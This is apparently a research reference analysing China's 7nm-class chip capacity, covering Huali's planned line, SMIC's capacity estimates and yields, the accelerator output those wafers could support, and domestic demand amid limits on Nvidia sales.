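As of early December, neither Huali nor any news outlet had confirmed that the line had reached its target of a few thousand wafers a month. There were also no public reports of commercial 7nm output, yields, customers beyond Biren and Huawei, or a change to the target.

The little indirect evidence available suggests that Huali was not selling 7nm chips by late summer. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026), published by Tom's Hardware on 20 August, still described SMIC as China's only 7nm-class foundry. The article is about SMIC's results and mentions this only in passing, so it is limited evidence.

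Hua Hong's more recent announcements concern other fabs. On 4 December Hua Hong Grace said it was still installing equipment and tuning the line at its new Wuxi plant and expected production to begin in 2027, TMTPost reported. Hua Hong Grace would have no particular reason to mention the 7nm line, because it does not own that line.

The silence is weak evidence of failure. Publicity would invite more US restrictions, and SMIC did not announce its own 7nm process either. TechInsights confirmed that process in 2022 by taking apart a bitcoin-mining chip. The first firm evidence of Huali's process may also come from a teardown, months after the chips go on sale. If Huali reached its planned capacity on the last day of 2026, the first wafers started at that rate would become finished accelerators around the end of May 2027, based on Epoch AI's five-month delay.

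## The advanced capacity of SMIC and China's plans to expand it

Until Huali sells 7nm chips, SMIC has in effect all of China's 7nm-class capacity. SMIC does not publish that capacity, and outside estimates for 2025 and early 2026 range from under 20,000 wafers a month to nearly 50,000. Huali's planned output of a few thousand wafers a month could therefore be a sizeable addition or a minor one.

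### SMIC's 7nm-class processes and the chips that share them

SMIC's second-generation 7nm process, N+2, became widely known in 2023, when Huawei released a flagship phone with a chip made on it. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, saw the phone as proof that US export limits were too loose to stop China. N+3, the denser third generation, is now the most advanced process SMIC runs in volume. Huawei uses it for the Kirin 9030 phone processor and, according to Epoch AI, for the logic dies of the Ascend 950 accelerator and its 2027 successor, the 960. Huawei's newest phones and accelerators therefore compete for N+3 capacity.

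SMIC's next process generations will not relieve the shortage much. Epoch AI expects N+4 to raise transistor density by only about 20% and to reach Huawei's accelerators in late 2028, with the Ascend 970. It also expects export controls on lithography to keep SMIC at 5nm- to 7nm-class processes until at least the end of the decade. If so, China can't count on denser processes for much more computing power per wafer, and will need more wafers.

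Many other companies want these wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips.

Patel and colleagues were less worried about the competition. In their baseline scenario, Huawei needed at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC to get millions of Ascend dies. They also argued that Huawei could free up capacity by making fewer phone processors, since Chinese rivals such as Xiaomi and Oppo can have theirs made at TSMC. China would still have enough phones, but Huawei would have fewer to sell because it can't openly order from TSMC. So far, Huawei has continued to release new phone processors.

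### The rival estimates

The lowest figure comes from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports that Nikkei's sources put China's output of relatively advanced chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers. The highest figure comes from a report by the investment bank Jefferies, which China Daily (2025) covered. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes a third estimate, from a client note by the Swiss bank UBS. The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production* cites a Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026, but the planned increase is hard to quantify without a starting figure.

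| Origin | Date | Wafers a month | Whose | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferies, via China Daily | July 2025 | Nearly 50,000 in 2025 | SMIC | Production, evidently on advanced lines only |
| Financial Times, via The Standard | August 2025 | Twice the 2025 level in 2026 | SMIC | Capacity for 7nm chips |
| Patel and colleagues, SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 45,000 by end-2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC | Capacity at 7nm and below |
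| Nikkei, via TrendForce | February 2026 | Under 20,000 | China | Output at 7nm and potentially 5nm performance levels |
| UBS, via Tom's Hardware | Quoted February 2026 | 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025 | China | Several "advanced" fabs, apparently including 22nm and 28nm |

The two highest estimates may not be independent. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis modeled SMIC approaching 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 by expanding in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. Jefferies gave the same number and cities, so the bank may have been using SemiAnalysis's work.

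### Whether Nikkei's figures are monthly

TrendForce's summary and Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) both give Nikkei's numbers as "wafers", without a time period. Tom's Hardware interprets them as wafer starts per month.

Tom's Hardware is almost certainly right to read Nikkei's figures as monthly. The industry normally states capacity by the month, and Reuters calls one of Nikkei's targets "capacity". Annual figures would also be too low to meet Huawei's needs. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 460 phone processors the size of Huawei's Kirin 9020 (137 mm²). If China made fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a year, it could get at most about 9 million of these chips from them, even if every die worked and SMIC made nothing else. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, according to Epoch AI, and it needs accelerators as well.

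### What SMIC reports about itself

SMIC publishes capacity only for the whole company, in 8-inch wafer equivalents. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) reports a capacity of 1,116,800 of these a month in the third quarter of 2026. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so this equals about 496,000 12-inch wafers a month. If SMIC's advanced capacity is between 20,000 and 60,000 of these a month, it is 4% to 12% of the total.

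SMIC was running at nearly full capacity in the third quarter, when its utilisation rose to 97.3% from 93.7% in the second. SMIC calculates utilisation by dividing the number of wafers it produced by its estimated capacity. Revenue per wafer averaged about $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent, or roughly $2,270 for a 12-inch wafer. That was 1.8% more than in the second quarter and about 11% more than a year earlier, partly because the product mix changed.

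These record results are poor evidence about 7nm. SMIC attributed its second-quarter growth in wafer shipments mainly to AI-related chips other than processors, according to AnySilicon's *SMIC Q2 2026 Revenue Surpasses $3 Billion*. These include the power-management and controller chips that surround an accelerator in a server, many of which SMIC can make on old processes. SMIC negotiated higher prices where its capacity was tightest, and these began to take effect in the third quarter. Management expects firm prices for AI-supporting, automotive and specialty chips but sees no basis for raising them on phone chips, according to *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, a note from the brokerage Everbright Securities (付 and 王, 2026).

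Co-CEO Zhao Haijun said in November that phone orders had weakened and that SMIC was using the freed capacity for specialty memory and power-management chips, as 第一财经's *中芯国际联合CEO赵海军：第四季度淡季不淡 预计出货量保持稳健* (2026) reports. He didn't mention accelerators. He also expected utilisation to fall slightly in the fourth quarter, partly because SMIC would start more wafers for engineering and research.

SMIC does not expect the general shortage to end soon. According to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, Zhao said the prevailing industry view is that a severe capacity crunch in 2027 will last until the middle or second half of 2028.

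### Why the estimates differ so much

Some estimates cover all of China and others only SMIC, but this difference does not explain the gap between them. Nikkei's figure is the lowest even though it covers the whole country, so adjusting for this would, if anything, widen the gap.

The choice of processes better explains the UBS figure. Tom's Hardware understands UBS to be counting 22nm and 28nm lines as well as 7nm ones, and infers that 7nm capacity alone must be considerably smaller than 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. UBS's wording is also ambiguous. It says that "combined capacity expansion" could be 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025. Tom's Hardware treats the 2025 figure as China's existing capacity, but UBS may have meant the amount added each year. China would then have added 80,000 to 110,000 wafers a month over the two years, which is plausible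 only if the figures include 22nm and 28nm lines. On either reading, the UBS figure shouldn't be averaged with the others.

That leaves Nikkei and SemiAnalysis, which both appear to mean 7nm-class processes and still differ by more than 25,000 wafers a month. Nikkei refers to output and SemiAnalysis to capacity, so idle lines could in principle account for the difference. SMIC's own results allow a rough test:

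| Quarter of 2026 | Total capacity, 12-inch wafers a month | Utilisation | Idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 479,000 | 93.1% | 33,000 |
| Third | 496,000 | 97.3% | 13,000 |

When Nikkei published in February, idle 7nm lines could have explained the gap only if they made up about three quarters of SMIC's idle capacity, which is possible but unlikely. By the third quarter, the whole company had idle capacity of only about 13,000 wafers a month.

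A more likely explanation is that SemiAnalysis counts equipment that SMIC has bought but doesn't yet include in its own capacity. Zhao has acknowledged that the company owns machines it can't yet use. Some machines can also run more than one process, so an estimate based on equipment may include wafers that SMIC uses for older chips.

SMIC's phone revenue also gives some reason to doubt that it was making 60,000 advanced wafers a month by autumn 2026. Chips for smartphones, on all processes, brought in about $440 million in the third quarter, roughly 10% less than a year earlier. If SMIC had made 60,000 advanced wafers a month and used 20,000 for Huawei's accelerators, the most that Patel and colleagues allowed for in their baseline, it would have had 40,000 left. If all of those had gone to phone processors, SMIC would have earned at most $3,700 per wafer. That looks too low for 7nm, because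 the company averages $2,270 per wafer across all its processes, many of them far simpler. This evidence isn't decisive, because other AI chip designers may have taken many of the remaining wafers, or SMIC may record some phone processors under another heading.

The evidence suggests that SMIC's wafer output in early 2026 was closer to Nikkei's figure, and that the capacity of the equipment it had bought was closer to SemiAnalysis's. Its working capacity was probably between the two. Patel and colleagues called their estimate conservative, but they published it before Zhao disclosed the problem with unusable tools.

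### Huali's planned share

Reuters reported only "a few thousand" wafers a month for Huali, so the volumes of 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 below are illustrations. Each percentage compares Huali's capacity with an estimate of existing capacity.

| Huali's capacity, wafers a month | Against 20,000 (Nikkei's upper limit, February 2026) | Against 45,000 (SemiAnalysis, end-2025) | Against 60,000 (SemiAnalysis, 2026) |
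|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 4% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 15% | 7% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 25% | 11% | 8% |

The 20,000 column probably overstates Huali's importance. Huali's target is for the end of 2026, ten months after Nikkei's report, and SMIC was expanding in the meantime. If SMIC started from just under 20,000 wafers and doubled its capacity, as the Financial Times reported, Huali's 3,000 wafers would equal about 8% of the doubled capacity. But Nikkei gave 20,000 as a ceiling, so SMIC's actual capacity in February could have been lower.

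All these percentages compare capacity and make no allowance for Huali's early yields, which will probably be lower than SMIC's.

### The targets for 2027 and 2030

According to Nikkei's sources, China wants to raise its advanced output to 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, or between early 2027 and early 2028. Huali's line is part of this plan, since Nikkei lists Hua Hong among the companies expected to contribute. If China needs another 80,000 wafers a month, 3,000 from Huali would be about 4% of the increase.

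How ambitious the target of 100,000 is depends on the starting point. From 20,000, it requires a fivefold increase. But SemiAnalysis already expected SMIC alone to reach 80,000 in 2027, so other manufacturers would need to supply only 20,000. Tom's Hardware likewise called a doubling from 50,000 realistic if SMIC had the right equipment and could put it into production.

Zhao said in early 2026 that SMIC would add capacity that year for about 40,000 12-inch wafers a month, across all its processes. It added roughly 8,000 in the second quarter and 9,000 in the third. Expanding advanced capacity from 20,000 wafers a month to 100,000 in two years would also mean adding 40,000 a year, so SMIC would have to devote its entire expansion to advanced chips or leave much of the work to other companies. Tom's Hardware expects most of SMIC's new capacity to be for older processes. SMIC has good commercial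 reasons to favor those, because customers are short of power-management and memory chips.

UBS gave a higher target of 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. It attributed the figure to industry discussions about what China wants, so it isn't the bank's own forecast. If UBS's figure includes 22nm and 28nm lines, it and Nikkei's 100,000 could both come from the same plan.

Some of Nikkei's sources also mentioned a goal of adding another 500,000 wafers a month by 2030. The Tom's Hardware headline gives 500,000 as the total, but both its article and TrendForce's describe it as an addition, which on top of the 100,000 would bring China to 600,000. SMIC's entire capacity today, including decades-old processes, is about 496,000. Adding 500,000 in the three years after 2027 would mean almost 170,000 wafers of new monthly capacity each year, over four times what SMIC planned to add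 in 2026, so the goal is better understood as an ambition than as a construction schedule.

### The Huawei-linked fabs

Huawei-linked companies could supply some of the capacity that SMIC and Hua Hong don't. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year, and two more in 2026. At full production, the three could together exceed SMIC's output from similar lines at the time of the report, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025). The newspaper could not establish who owned the plants, and Huawei said it had no plans for its own fabs. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates them.

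Nikkei named some of the companies involved. PengXinWei is a research base for Huawei and runs pilot production lines. Dongguan Guangmao Technologies aims to make chips on processes more advanced than 10nm. JHICC, a memory maker on a US blacklist, lets Chinese suppliers test new equipment and materials on a working production line. This helps the national plan but doesn't add any 7nm wafers.

The network's large equipment purchases are the best evidence that it is serious. SemiAnalysis estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, more than half of it with US companies. That would have made it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and Patel and colleagues say it bought almost nothing in 2022. The spending covers memory, packaging and optics as well as logic chips, so it can't be used to calculate 7nm wafer output.

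Evidence of production is much weaker. A fab that began making AI chips at the end of 2025 should have had finished products by mid-2026, yet in August 2026 James still described SMIC as China's only 7nm-class foundry. The first plant may be behind schedule, still tuning its process, or producing chips that outsiders attribute to SMIC. Nobody has published a capacity figure for any of the three plants, so adding them to the current total would be guesswork.

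### Whether China can get the tools

SMIC's main problem at the start of 2026 was an incomplete set of machines. Zhao told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not yet have bought the supporting equipment, so the machines it had "may not be able to form production lines this year." He blamed "external factors" and did not name the tools or the process they were for. Tom's Hardware presumes that at least some were for advanced chips.

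The mismatch is a predictable result of how Chinese companies have dealt with export controls. Patel and colleagues explain that the US usually signals new restrictions in advance, and that Japan and the Netherlands often match them six months later or not at all. Chinese fabs use that time to order years' worth of machines. They can also obtain some restricted tools through third countries, because Japan and the Netherlands have no matching controls on re-exports. A fab can therefore stockpile the machines it might lose access to, but not necessarily in the right proportions.

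SMIC's co-CEO, Zhao Haijun, said that by November equipment supply was tight worldwide, delivery times had lengthened and some deliveries were uncertain, according to 东方财富网's *中芯国际联合CEO赵海军：全年销售收入预计超120亿美元 同比增长近三成* (2026). He said this would not affect the expansion SMIC had planned for 2026, though it might disrupt the timing of its spending. Since that plan covers all processes, SMIC could meet it without adding 7nm capacity.

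Lithography gives a sense of what the larger targets require. Patel and colleagues consider ASML's NXT:1980 immersion scanners fully capable of making 7nm-class chips, and noted in September 2025 that ASML could still sell them to China, including to some SMIC sites. The calculation used earlier for Huali, with one minute per exposure and 34 to 85 exposures per wafer, can be scaled up:

| Added capacity, wafers a month | Scanners needed, running without a break |
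|---|---|
| 3,000 (Huali, as an illustration) | 2 to 6 |
| 80,000 (from 20,000 to the 100,000 target) | 60 to 160 |
| 500,000 (the 2030 goal) | 390 to 980 |

ASML expects to ship 130 immersion scanners in 2026. Making an extra 80,000 wafers a month would require from about half a year to more than a year of output at that rate, though Chinese fabs have been buying scanners for years and may already own many of the ones they need. The 2030 goal would require three to seven and a half years of output. Using older types of scanner for some layers could lower these requirements, while downtime and rework would raise them.

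Chinese-made scanners can't fill a gap of that size soon. Even if the roughly 25 machines Aishengna planned for 2026 and 2027 all worked as well as ASML's, they would support only about 13,000 to 32,000 wafers a month. Moving to N+4 would widen the gap, because denser patterns need more exposures, so each scanner would process fewer wafers.

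## How many accelerators Huali's wafers could make

If Huali's line makes 3,000 wafers a month, a plausible reading of its target, it could supply logic dies for about 900,000 accelerators a year the size of Huawei's Ascend 950, or about 260,000 the size of the older Ascend 910C. These estimates don't account for packaging losses, and they assume that Huali keeps the line full all year at the yield Epoch AI assumes for a phone chip made by SMIC. The accelerator figures were calculated for this reference, and only the wafer count comes from people who knew the project, through a Reuters report published in Dawn.

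### What one wafer yields

Each accelerator needs two logic dies, each about 665 mm² in the 910C or 400 mm² in the 950. The gross-die formula gives about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones per 300 mm wafer. Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley counts 78 of the larger dies per wafer, so the formula is accurate enough for this estimate.

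The defect density has to come from an assumption. The phone-chip yield that Epoch AI assumes, 70% for a 137 mm² die, implies about 0.26 defects per cm². At that density the exponential formula gives:

Y(665 mm²) = exp(−6.65 × 0.26) ≈ 18%

Y(400 mm²) = exp(−4.00 × 0.26) ≈ 35%

| Per wafer | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross dies | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 17.7% | 35.3% |
| Good dies | 14.2 | 50.6 |
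| Accelerators, at two dies each | 7.1 | 25.3 |

The decimals are there to make the arithmetic easy to follow; the inputs don't justify that precision.

A wafer therefore supplies about three and a half times as many 950s as 910Cs, because 1.8 times as many of the 950's smaller dies fit on a wafer and each is twice as likely to work. If Huawei had put the 950's 800 mm² of logic on one large die, a wafer would hold about 65 of them and only 8 would work.

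This gain depends on testing the dies before assembly. If the packaging company paired untested dies, both dies would work in only 12% of pairs, and the wafer would supply about 9 accelerators instead of 25.

The 950's advantage is smaller when measured in computing power. Epoch AI rates the 950 at about half of an Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022, and Epoch AI's production totals imply that a 910C is roughly 0.8 of an H100. On paper, a wafer of 950 dies provides the computing power of 13 H100s, and a wafer of 910C dies provides that of 5 or 6.

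### Output over a full year

The table below multiplies these results by twelve months of wafers. Its last column lowers the yield of the 400 mm² die to 20%. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report of that yield for the largest dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips.

| Wafers a month | 910C size, 18% yield | 950 size, 35% yield | 950 size, 20% yield |
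|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 170,000 | 610,000 | 340,000 |
| 3,000 | 260,000 | 910,000 | 520,000 |
| 5,000 | 430,000 | 1,520,000 | 860,000 |

The highest figure is about nine times the lowest, although every row is consistent with "a few thousand wafers". Die size and yield together account for more of that spread than the vague wafer target does.

Packaging losses would reduce all of these numbers. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages survive assembly when it estimates Huawei's past use of memory. At that rate, 3,000 wafers a month would give about 730,000 accelerators of the 950's size or 205,000 of the 910C's. A purported photograph of one version of the 950 shows what look like separate input/output dies beside the two logic dies. If those came from the same 7nm line, they would use some of its wafers, but designers often use an older process for such circuits.

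The exponential formula probably errs in the other direction, because real defects cluster. The clustered formula that Du and colleagues use, with α at 2, gives yields of 41% for the 400 mm² die and 26% for the 665 mm² die, once the defect density is raised to 0.285 per cm² to keep the phone chip's yield at 70%. At 3,000 wafers a month, output would be about 1.05 million accelerators the size of the 950 or 380,000 the size of the 910C. The choice of formula therefore changes the 910C estimate a good deal but the 950 estimate only modestly.

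### Published yields for SMIC

No yield figure for Huali is public, so SMIC's yields are the nearest guide. Three of the figures below come from two press reports that TrendForce summarised, the later one in *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025). The others come from Morgan Stanley, Bloomberg and a Goldman Sachs forecast reported by the South Korean outlet Edaily.

| Origin | Date | What it covers | Yield |
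|---|---|---|---|
| Press report, via TrendForce | Late 2024 | Ascend 910C | About 20% |
| Same report | Late 2024 | Ascend 910B | About 50% |
| Financial Times, via TrendForce | February 2025 | Huawei's latest AI chips | Nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier |
| Morgan Stanley, via Zafar | 2025 | Ascend 910B | 30% by the end of 2025, 70% by 2027 |
| Bloomberg, via Tom's Hardware | Late 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies, on N+2 | About 20% |
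| Goldman Sachs, via Edaily | August 2026 | SMIC's advanced processes | 23% in 2026, 50% in 2030, 75% in 2035 |

The 910B is a single-die accelerator and the 910C contains two of the same dies, so their die yields should be about equal, and the table shouldn't be read as a trend. The gap between 50% and 20% makes more sense if the lower figure counts finished packages. If half of all dies work and they aren't tested before packaging, both dies in a package would work 25% of the time, and a few assembly failures would lower that to 20%.

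It is also unclear who made the dies that the 2024 figures describe. Huawei had obtained large numbers of 910B dies from TSMC through shell companies, and SMIC began increasing its own production only in the third quarter of 2024, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*.

Some yield estimates would put Huali's output well above the 900,000 accelerators calculated here. If 30% of 665 mm² dies work, as Morgan Stanley expected for 2025, the defect density is 0.18 per cm², and about 48% of 400 mm² dies made on the same process should work. At 3,000 wafers a month, that gives 1.25 million accelerators of the 950's size. If the Financial Times's 40% yield refers to the same 665 mm² die, the total would be almost 1.5 million.

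Goldman's estimate is the most recent and less encouraging. Edaily doesn't say what die size the estimate refers to. If the 23% yield applied to 400 mm² dies, annual output would be about 590,000. If it applied to 665 mm² dies, the defect density would be 0.22 per cm², a little better than the 0.26 used here.

Analysts also disagree about how many dies SMIC makes, which is a rough test of their yield estimates. 3DTested reports that JPMorgan expected Chinese fabs to produce 600,000 to 650,000 dies of about 700 mm² for Huawei in 2025. Morgan Stanley's inputs for the same year (7,000 wafers a month, 78 dies each, 30% yield) imply almost 2 million, and the forecast by Patel and colleagues implies about 2.5 million. These estimates differ about fourfold even though SMIC was already in production, and Huali's output is harder to estimate.

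In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that SMIC's newest process, N+3, would not be viable for large data-centre dies. It expected low yields because the process is new and relies on DUV lithography. But according to Epoch AI, Huawei was already making a version of the 950 in volume on N+3 in the first quarter of 2026. The 950's smaller dies may explain the discrepancy. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* argues that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes.

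For a fab that has trouble buying more machines, raising yield is the easier way to increase output. Raising the yield of a 400 mm² die from 20% to 35% would add as many accelerators as expanding the line from 3,000 to about 5,300 wafers a month. Over a longer period, new capacity matters more. Goldman expects the domestic supply of 7nm-and-below wafers to grow 46% a year through 2035, or roughly thirtyfold over nine years, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). If the bank's supply figure allows for yield, the rise in yield from 23% to 75% accounts for a factor of about three, and additional wafers account for a factor of about nine.

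### Where Huali could differ from SMIC

The assumption most likely to fail is that Huali matches SMIC's defect density. New lines usually do worse than established ones, and the penalty is severe for large dies because doubling the defect density squares the yield:

exp(−S·2D) = [exp(−S·D)]²

If the defect density were twice what is assumed, the yield of a 400 mm² die would fall from 35% to 12%, and that of a 665 mm² die from 18% to 3%. A line starting 3,000 wafers a month would then supply about 320,000 accelerators the size of the 950 a year, or 45,000 the size of the 910C. Huali would have little reason to make the larger die until its process improved.

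Tom's Hardware points out that Cambricon's yield of about 20% reflects both defects and dies that miss their frequency or voltage targets. A process that drifts can produce many such dies even when no particles land on the wafer. The exponential formula leaves out these losses. It also leaves out salvage, since a designer can sometimes switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest as a slower product.

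Huali may be able to start from SMIC's experience. In June 2026 Ahmad and Wagner reported that SMIC was licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government had directed it to. Their report supports a guess heise online made in March, although they do not say how they know. A licence could spare Huali much of the work of developing a working process, and would make it easier for Huawei to move existing designs to Huali.

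Huali's yield could differ from SMIC's. Each fab tunes its steps to its own machines, and the US halt may force Huali to use different etching and deposition tools from SMIC's. Even a design that already works at SMIC would need checking against Huali's process, probably some adjustment, and new prototypes before volume production.

The count also depends on which of the two processes Huali runs. SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, and Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3's basic logic cells as 9.5% smaller than N+2's in each direction. A 950 die redrawn for N+2 could therefore grow by as much as 22%, to about 490 mm². At the same defect density, a wafer would hold 114 of these dies, of which 28% would work, and 3,000 wafers a month would supply about 570,000 accelerators instead of 910,000. But N+2 is older and simpler, so Huali might have fewer defects on it and recover some of the difference.

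The 910C's die may also be larger than 665 mm² when a Chinese fab makes it. 3DTested thinks SMIC's version is probably closer to 700 mm², which would lower the estimate from 7.1 accelerators per wafer to 6.1.

Some wafers will not become accelerators. Huali needs test wafers to improve the process, Biren and other designers need prototypes, and phone processors are an attractive alternative use. At Epoch AI's assumed 70% yield, a wafer of 137 mm² phone chips gives about 320 good processors, compared with dies for 25 accelerators the size of the 950. If a quarter of the 3,000 monthly wafers went to tests, prototypes and other products, the annual figure for the 950 would fall to about 680,000.

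### When the chips would arrive

SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend accelerator, according to JPMorgan. 3DTested breaks this down into six months to finish the wafer and two for packaging and module assembly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* compares the eight months with around three at TSMC, but the TSMC figure seems to leave out packaging. 3DTested gives 90 to 100 days for a TSMC 7nm-class wafer and another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging, or four to five months.

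Multipatterning alone can't explain SMIC's slowness, because TSMC's original 7nm process also used only DUV lithography. 3DTested suggests SMIC may have too few of the better scanners, or slower tools and less automation. Huali could have the same problems, or avoid some of them while its line is small and its scanners are not overbooked.

Epoch AI measures its five-month delay, used earlier for the first output from Huali's full capacity, from the memory wafer. JPMorgan tracks the logic wafer, so its estimate is the better guide here. But that estimate dates from 2025 and concerns the 910C, so SMIC may have become faster since.

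With an eight-month cycle, a wafer had to enter the fab by the end of April 2026 to become an accelerator that year. That was about six weeks after Reuters reported that Huali was still preparing the process. Even with a five-month cycle, the deadline was the end of July. Capacity that Huali reaches in December therefore adds almost nothing to China's supply of accelerators in 2026.

The delay takes a large share of 2027 as well. If Huali starts 3,000 wafers every month from January, the first finished accelerators appear around the beginning of September, and only the wafers started from January through April are ready by the end of the year:

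| Time from wafer to accelerator | Wafers finished in 2027 | 910C size, 18% yield | 950 size, 35% yield | 950 size, 20% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight months | 12,000 | 85,000 | 300,000 | 170,000 |
| Five months | 21,000 | 150,000 | 530,000 | 300,000 |

With the eight-month cycle and a 35% yield, 2,000 wafers a month would make about 200,000 accelerators the size of the 950 in 2027, and 5,000 would make about 510,000. These figures also don't account for packaging losses.

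Any wafers Huali started while building up the line would add to the 2027 total. If capacity rose evenly from zero at the start of October 2026 to 3,000 wafers a month at the end of December, the line could start 4,500 wafers in those three months, enough for about 114,000 accelerators of the 950's size at a 35% yield. The real number would probably be much lower, because the earliest wafers are the most likely to be used for tests and to have the worst yields.

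A long cycle also slows process improvement. At 3,000 starts a month and six months in the fab, Huali would have 18,000 unfinished wafers on the line, and a fault that shows up only when the dies are tested could already be in all of them.

If wafer starts hold steady, Huali's initial capacity would first supply a full calendar year of accelerators in 2028. Any wafers the line adds after April 2027 would reach customers in 2028 or later.

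## China's demand for domestic accelerators

Chinese companies want more AI chips than domestic foundries can make. Some reports measure this demand by how much buyers would spend, and others by how many accelerators chip designers plan to ship. Neither figure is directly comparable with Huali's planned capacity, which is measured in wafers. Adding the two figures together would also count some accelerators twice, because Alibaba and ByteDance design some of the chips they use.

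### What Chinese buyers would purchase

In early December 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report based on four unnamed people. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. It was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to domestic suppliers, and would move most of it if it lost access to Nvidia altogether. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas. None of the three had decided how much to move, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce its new rules.

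Half of 30 billion yuan is a little over $2 billion. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's 950 with faster memory. Tencent could buy about 105,000 accelerators at that price if it spent nothing on servers or networking. Making them would take about 350 wafers a month for a year at 25 accelerators per wafer, the yield case used earlier for the 950. Tencent's partial switch alone would therefore use more than a tenth of the capacity of a line making 3,000 wafers a month.

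The domestic share of spending is rising, but total spending may fall. Three of Reuters' sources expect AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expects Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company's AI cloud business grew 53% in the latest quarter, but that Wu expects growth of 30% to 45% until Alibaba's own chips ship. The slowdown seems to come more from a shortage of chips than a lack of customers. AI startups have the same problem. Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI has warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

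State-backed data centres and AI laboratories add to the three companies' demand. Huawei is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 accelerators, according to 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), an account of a September press session with Huawei executives. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to be training frontier models within two years, and says they will need clusters of about this size. If each built one from chips like the 950, they would need 1.5 to 1.8 million accelerators in total, which would take 2,600 to 3,000 wafers a month for two years. The forecast covers only training, and it is probably generous because Huawei sells the clusters.

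All the forecasts of the whole market predate the November rules. Tom's Hardware reports that Morgan Stanley expects Chinese AI chip sales to reach $67 billion by 2030. TrendForce predicted in December 2025 that China's market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60% in 2026 and that domestic suppliers would take about half of it. Bernstein, a research firm, estimated that Nvidia had 66% of the Chinese market in 2024 and thought its share could fall to about 8% in the coming years, with domestic companies under pressure to meet up to 80% of demand. Forecasts of sales revenue are an unreliable guide to the number of chips sold, because scarcity raises prices. The price of Huawei's main inference chip, the 950PR, reportedly rose by about 20% after DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 with software tuned for Huawei's chips.

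### What Nvidia can still sell in China

Nvidia has stopped shipping AI chips to China. The US has never allowed it to sell its best current chips there, but in December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200, an older Hopper-generation model. Nvidia had to route the chips through the US so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

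US approval of Nvidia's H200 exports to China led to few sales. US regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, but Beijing told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations, and the chips were stuck at customs. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a US commerce official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. Washington was licensing more buyers at the time, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible.

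Beijing relaxed its position slightly in the summer and began to license imports case by case. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The American licences allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia.

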